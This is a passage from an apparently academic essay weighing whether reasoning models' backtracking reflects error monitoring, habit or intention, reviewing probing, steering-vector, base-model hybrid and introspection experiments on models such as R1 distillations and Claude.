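Cui and Ye say the model can "be wrong, notice, and recover". The data show it being wrong and sometimes recovering, but they don't show that it notices. The same reversals would occur without any error detection if the network produced a quick association first and a more accurate answer more slowly, and the slower answer then replaced the quick one.

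Only 52% of the reversals ended at the right option. The paper reports that instances with a reversal were 34% more accurate than the rest, which implies an accuracy of about 39% for the rest. (If the difference were 34 percentage points, their accuracy would be 18%, below chance.) The higher accuracy doesn't show that reversing helped, because the instances without a reversal include those where the model chose a wrong option at the start and kept it.

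Cui and Ye mention no outcome reward in the model's training, only the varying number of passes, so their result is little evidence of what reward adds. But it suggests that a network can abandon a tempting answer without producing any words that signal revision.

### How far this supports monitoring, and why it stops short of intention

These results only moderately favour monitoring over blind habit. R1 and GPT-OSS revise more in traces where the answer is unsettled, and activations often carry some information about whether an answer is right. But none of these studies compares two similar-looking points in traces on the same question and shows that "wait" is more likely at the one with an internal sign of error. Without such evidence, a habit of revising on hard questions or after awkward text could explain much of what the probes have found.

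That link still wouldn't establish intention in Bratman's sense. The probes detect which answer a model favours, or how likely the answer is to be right, and a simple error detector would have both kinds of information without any goal or plan. A test for intention would have to look at what happens later in the trace. For example, after a model writes that it will check by substitution, researchers could interrupt it with an unrelated calculation and test whether the plan is still present in its activations several lines later. They would also have to show that the stored plan causes the model to return to the substitution, since a probe can detect a plan that the model doesn't use.

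## What happens when the internal activity is changed

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they find, so researchers also change the activations while keeping the text the same. If adding a pattern to the activations makes a model backtrack more, and subtracting it makes the model backtrack less, then that pattern can influence backtracking. But the pattern may not be what normally causes backtracking, because the artificial change can be larger than any that occurs naturally.

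### Turning backtracking up and down

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, changed the activations of three distilled R1 models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They collected traces for 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked the passages where a model dropped its approach for another. From these they computed a steering vector as a difference of means:

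$$u=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p\in D_+}a(p)\;-\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{p\in D}a(p).$$

Here $D$ is the set of all traces and $D_+$ is the set of those with backtracking. In the first sum, $a(p)$ is one layer's average activation over the backtracking passages of trace $p$, including the token just before each passage. In the second, it is the layer's average activation over the whole trace. Suppose a layer computed only two numbers per token, which averaged (3, 1) around backtracking and (1, 1) overall. The steering vector would be (2, 0), because only the first number differs. While the model writes a new trace, a program adds this vector to the layer's activations or subtracts it from them.

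To choose the layer, Venhoff and colleagues estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities. If $L$ measures that change, adding a small vector $u$ to a layer's activation $a$ alters $L$ by about $u\cdot\partial L/\partial a$, which takes much less computation than running the model again for every layer. They chose layers near the middle of each network, such as layer 12 of 32 in the Llama model.

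On 50 new tasks, adding the vector increased the share of text that showed backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. A vector for expressed uncertainty worked the same way and pointed partly in the same direction, which would make sense if these models tend to express uncertainty before they backtrack.

This is good evidence that something inside the models controls how much they backtrack. It is weaker evidence about why they backtrack, because the vector came partly from backtracking passages and may encode what such passages look like. The experiment also measured how much the models backtracked, not whether they did so in the right places. If subtracting the vector had disabled a mechanism that monitors for errors, more errors should have remained in the final answers, while traces without errors should have turned out about as well as before. Venhoff and colleagues say it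 is still unknown whether their findings extend to models trained with reinforcement learning.

### A direction taken from the base model

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause of backtracking using activations from before it began. (This is not the Ward whose definition of intention appeared earlier.) They had R1-Distill-Llama-8B write traces for 300 questions, then ran both it and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the same text and computed a steering vector from each model's activations.

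The best vectors came from layer 10, at positions 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, which is usually the beginning of the previous sentence. They worked better than vectors taken from the start of the backtracking itself.

The base model had not written the traces, but the vector from its activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector had this effect on the base model at any strength they tried. Ward, Lin and colleagues compared the two directions by their cosine similarity,

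$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The value was about 0.74. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would score close to 0, so the two models evidently represent much the same thing at these points. On their interpretation, fine-tuning taught the distilled model to respond to this existing representation by backtracking.

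It is unclear what the direction represents. In one of the paper's traces, about an ant crossing a cube, the model writes that unfolding the cube "might complicate things", then begins the next paragraph with "wait, another approach". A base model could recognise the first remark as hedging without any information about whether the approach was failing. The direction might therefore represent trouble with the problem, or only the kind of prose that comes before a change of approach. The monitoring account requires it to represent trouble, or at least doubt.

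Ward, Lin and colleagues multiplied the layer-10 vector by the matrix that the network uses to turn its last layer's output into word scores, and found no significant boost for tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost such tokens directly, but were worse at producing backtracking. The layer-10 vector must therefore act through further processing in the layers above it, rather than simply by raising the odds of "wait".

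#### Limits of the result

The study covers a single distilled model. The direction is active throughout much of that model's text and doesn't reliably predict backtracking, since each sometimes occurs without the other. Steering worked only at moderate strengths, not small ones. Ward, Lin and colleagues suspect they have found one of several such signals that the model combines.

Random noise also made "wait" more common, though much less than the steering vector did, and the text seemed to stay coherent. There are at least two possible explanations. If the model monitors its own computation, it might produce "wait" when it detects the disturbance caused by the noise. Or the noise might push the model towards common ways of starting a sentence, and "wait" is very common in its training text.

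The measure of success was the proportion of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Without steering, GPT-4o classified 63% of the sentences containing "wait" as backtracking. At the two highest steering strengths reported for this comparison, it classified only 48% that way. The researchers' own reading gave a higher figure, about 83%, partly because GPT-4o had classified some backtracking as uncertainty. Still, the drop suggests that strong steering adds these words more readily than it adds backtracking.

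### Building a reasoning model from its base

If fine-tuning mostly connects existing parts, a base model should be able to reason much better when something tells it which part to use. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of base and trained models. They first sorted the sentences in each trained model's traces into 5 to 15 categories. For this they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes activations as a mixture of a few recurring patterns. They then built a hybrid from two components:

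- **Mechanisms.** Each category has a steering vector for the base model. Training adjusted these vectors so that the base model became more likely to write the trained model's next token at places where the two models disagreed.
- **A heuristic.** The trained model's activations determine which category applies at each point, and therefore which vector to use.

The hybrid writes one token at a time. Both models process the text so far, and if they predict the same next token, the program writes it. Otherwise, the program identifies the category from the trained model's activations and adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, about 37% of the way through its layers. A small additional network sets the vector's strength, and the steered base model supplies the token.

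Venhoff and colleagues measure success as the share of the accuracy gap that the hybrid closes:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{hybrid}-\text{base}}{\text{trained}-\text{base}}.$$

The clearest comparison is between three trained models that started from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B. The table gives their results on MATH500.

| Trained model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Recovery | Tokens steered |
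|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | zero-RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 59.8% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14.3% | 22.7% |

The four zero-RL pairs recovered an average of 76% of the gap across three sets of mathematics problems. The paper gives 11% for models trained by imitation, but that average includes QwQ-32B. The four purely distilled pairs averaged about 8.5%, and the two smallest recovered almost nothing. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base model already has, while imitation also changes the mechanisms.

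The 76% average depends heavily on small models and easy problems. The hybrid with 0.5 billion parameters recovered 95% of the gap on MATH500 and slightly more than all of it on another set of competition problems. It always chose its most likely token, while the trained model sampled at random, which may have helped the hybrid. On the same two sets, the hybrid recovered about 50% of the gap at 7 billion parameters, and 60% and 49% at 32 billion. At these two sizes, the closest to R1-Zero, the hybrid lacks up to about half of what reinforcement learning added on harder problems. R1-Zero is still about twenty times larger than the 32-billion-parameter model.

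### Whether training taught only the timing

The slogan "when, not how" is stronger than the hybrid can support, because the trained model is running at every step. It identifies the points where the base model is about to write something different from what the trained model would write, and it selects the category of step, such as checking or calculating. Its tokens were also the targets for training the vectors and the network that sets their strength. If the hybrid does much better than the base model alone, the base model can evidently carry out many of the steps. But the trained model's interventions also draw on whatever it has learned about solving the problem, so they convey more than timing.

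Venhoff and colleagues reply that the interventions are too sparse to pass on answers, since the program steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the zero-RL pairs. But sparseness alone doesn't show that the trained model contributes only timing. In a 500-token solution with 6% of its tokens steered, 30 choices among 15 categories could carry up to $30\times\log_2 15\approx117$ bits, and the choice of positions could carry about 160 more. A whole number from 0 to 999 needs only 10 bits. These capacities are upper limits, and there is no sign that the hybrid passes answers in code.

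The control experiments are better evidence for the claim. On two zero-RL pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap over two of the problem sets, while steering with a randomly chosen category at the right positions recovered only 20% to 28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also made the small model worse than its base, though the large one still recovered 28%. So the base model can't be improving just because something disturbs it where it was about to go wrong. It needs the right kind of steering, and a handful of vectors is probably too small to store a new ability to do mathematics.

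However, the controls don't separate timing from knowledge of the problem. To test this, one could replace the trained model with a small classifier that chooses the moments and categories from the base model's activations alone. If recovery stayed high, the base model would be missing something fairly simple about timing. If recovery dropped sharply, the trained model was probably contributing more than that.

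The result is also weaker evidence about revision than the slogan suggests. The recovery figure combines all the categories, including ordinary calculation, and there is no separate figure for backtracking. All four zero-RL models come from the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, and Kou and colleagues found that its 32-billion-parameter member almost never writes "wait". The size of the gap also depends on how researchers prompt the base model. Qwen2.5-32B scores 61% here but scored 10.8% and 35.8% in Kou and colleagues' two tests. Some of the recovered accuracy may come from getting the base model to set out its work properly, which needn't involve revision.

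The low figures for distilled models may mean that imitation changed the mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that one vector per category is too crude to reproduce those mechanisms. Distilled models disagree with their base models at more tokens, so the vectors have more to reproduce.

Even if reinforcement learning did teach the model when to go back, it could have taught a habit, such as going back after every intermediate result. To distinguish intention from habit, researchers would have to check whether the model learned to go back after errors, and the hybrid experiments don't do this.

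### Whether a model can recognise words it didn't intend

The nearest direct experiment on represented intention involves conversation rather than mathematics. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic first announced the work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025). Lindsey gave a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of its own reply. He then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model typically answered that it was an accident.

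Lindsey then added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the inserted reply. He had computed the vector by subtracting the average activations for 100 other words from those for a request about bread. With that change, Claude Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. The visible text was identical in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its earlier internal state.

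The controls make general disruption an unlikely explanation. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Lindsey did not get the same effect by adding a vector for a different word, or by adding the right vector after the reply. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed it most clearly, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree. Lindsey plots the fall in disavowals but gives no rate in the text.

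In a related experiment, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, and it raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. No base model's success rate exceeded its false alarm rate. Lindsey calls these abilities highly unreliable.

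One of the failures contains a revision marker. With "amphitheaters" injected at a late layer, the model first wrote that it detected nothing. It then used the word where it made no sense, wrote "wait, that's odd", and changed its answer. Unlike in most cases, we know what caused the odd word. But the model may only have reacted to seeing the word in its own output, and it had already been told in the question to look for something strange.

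#### Objections and a partial replication

A model that answers "it was an accident" is rejecting Anscombe's question "Why?", much like the man whose hand flinched. Lindsey's experiment shows that such answers have some basis in what happened inside the model. It also shows that they can easily be wrong, because the model accepted a word it had never chosen as its own and gave a reason for choosing it.

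The word "intention" is also rather strong here. Lindsey suggests that the model may compare the inserted word with its earlier prediction of what it would say. That prediction could be a forecast, like the detective's list in the shopping example, and the results can be explained without assuming that it controls later steps. Keeping track of whether each word was expected is useful for predicting text, even in a network that has no plans.

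Critics have focused on the injected thoughts. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reproduced the detection result in large open models, but found that the models could often detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it. The models tended to guess common, concrete concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that detection can be accurate, but questions whether the model represents its own state or might instead be sensitive to irregularities and then report them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found moderate detection rates with no false positives, and traced detection to computations spread over many directions. It also found that the ability comes from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining.

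Sensitivity to irregularity might be enough for monitoring, since a model can go back when something looks wrong without representing its own thoughts as thoughts. The criticism matters more for intention, which requires the model to represent a particular goal, not just detect that something is unusual.

Those studies repeat only the detection of injected thoughts. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) came closer to repeating the test with inserted words, using a different method and an open-weight model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their study isn't an independent replication, because Lindsey also worked on the original. They used pairs of prompts such as "Think of a food" and "Describe haggis". When the prompt leaves the topic open, as the first one does, the model usually settles on a topic before it writes anything. They asked the model to answer and then to report whether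 someone else had written the beginning of its answer.

For each token, a network stores numbers that it uses when processing later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the numbers stored for the open prompt with those for the haggis prompt. When the model had chosen its own topic, this swap could make it wrongly report that the beginning of the text had been inserted. The swap worked at some point in the text in all eight subject areas, but a swap from the first written token worked in only five. When they had inserted text about haggis or a similar topic, the same swap made the model less likely to report the insertion. In the five areas they tested, the probability of a report fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01, except for chemical elements, where it fell to 0.16.

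The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before the model began to assess that answer. So the model seems to compare the stored topic with the written text when someone asks it to. This limits what we can infer from the result about a model that writes "wait" unprompted. Even without any question, the model was less certain about the tokens that followed an inserted beginning on a different topic, though this effect was weaker. But G. and Lindsey didn't test whether that uncertainty leads a model to go back.

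They found that trained models were more certain when continuing their own text than when continuing another model's. In OLMo-3 32B, this difference was essentially absent in the base model, appeared after fine-tuning and grew with reinforcement learning. When "wait" followed the arithmetic errors that Kou and colleagues planted, the model may therefore have been reacting partly to text it would not have written. This concern applies much less to Essential AI's tests, which used models that had only been pretrained.

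### Which account the interventions fit

Neither Lindsey's paper nor the follow-up studied revision. The models gave one-word replies or short descriptions, and nobody tested whether a stored intention made them return to a faulty step. The results make it more plausible that a model could hold a plan internally and compare its text with that plan, but they are not evidence that R1-Zero, or any other reasoning model, does so when it backtracks.

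The steering results fit a learned backtracking routine with an internal trigger. They count against the simplest habit account, in which the word "wait" comes first and triggers the rest, because a pattern of activity from the previous sentence can lead to the word without directly promoting it. But backtracking could still be a habit triggered by hedging prose or the end of an unpromising paragraph. The base-model direction is active in too much ordinary text to be a clean error signal by itself. I think monitoring is a reasonable hypothesis about these models, but the interventions don't clearly favour it over a habit triggered by such features of the text.

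None of this evidence requires the intention account, but G. and Lindsey's method could test it. After a model writes that it will check its result, researchers could replace the stored activations with those from a trace in which the model planned a different check, leaving the words unchanged. If the later steps followed the swapped plan, and the model returned to that plan after an interruption, something inside the model would serve part of the function that Bratman assigns to an intention.
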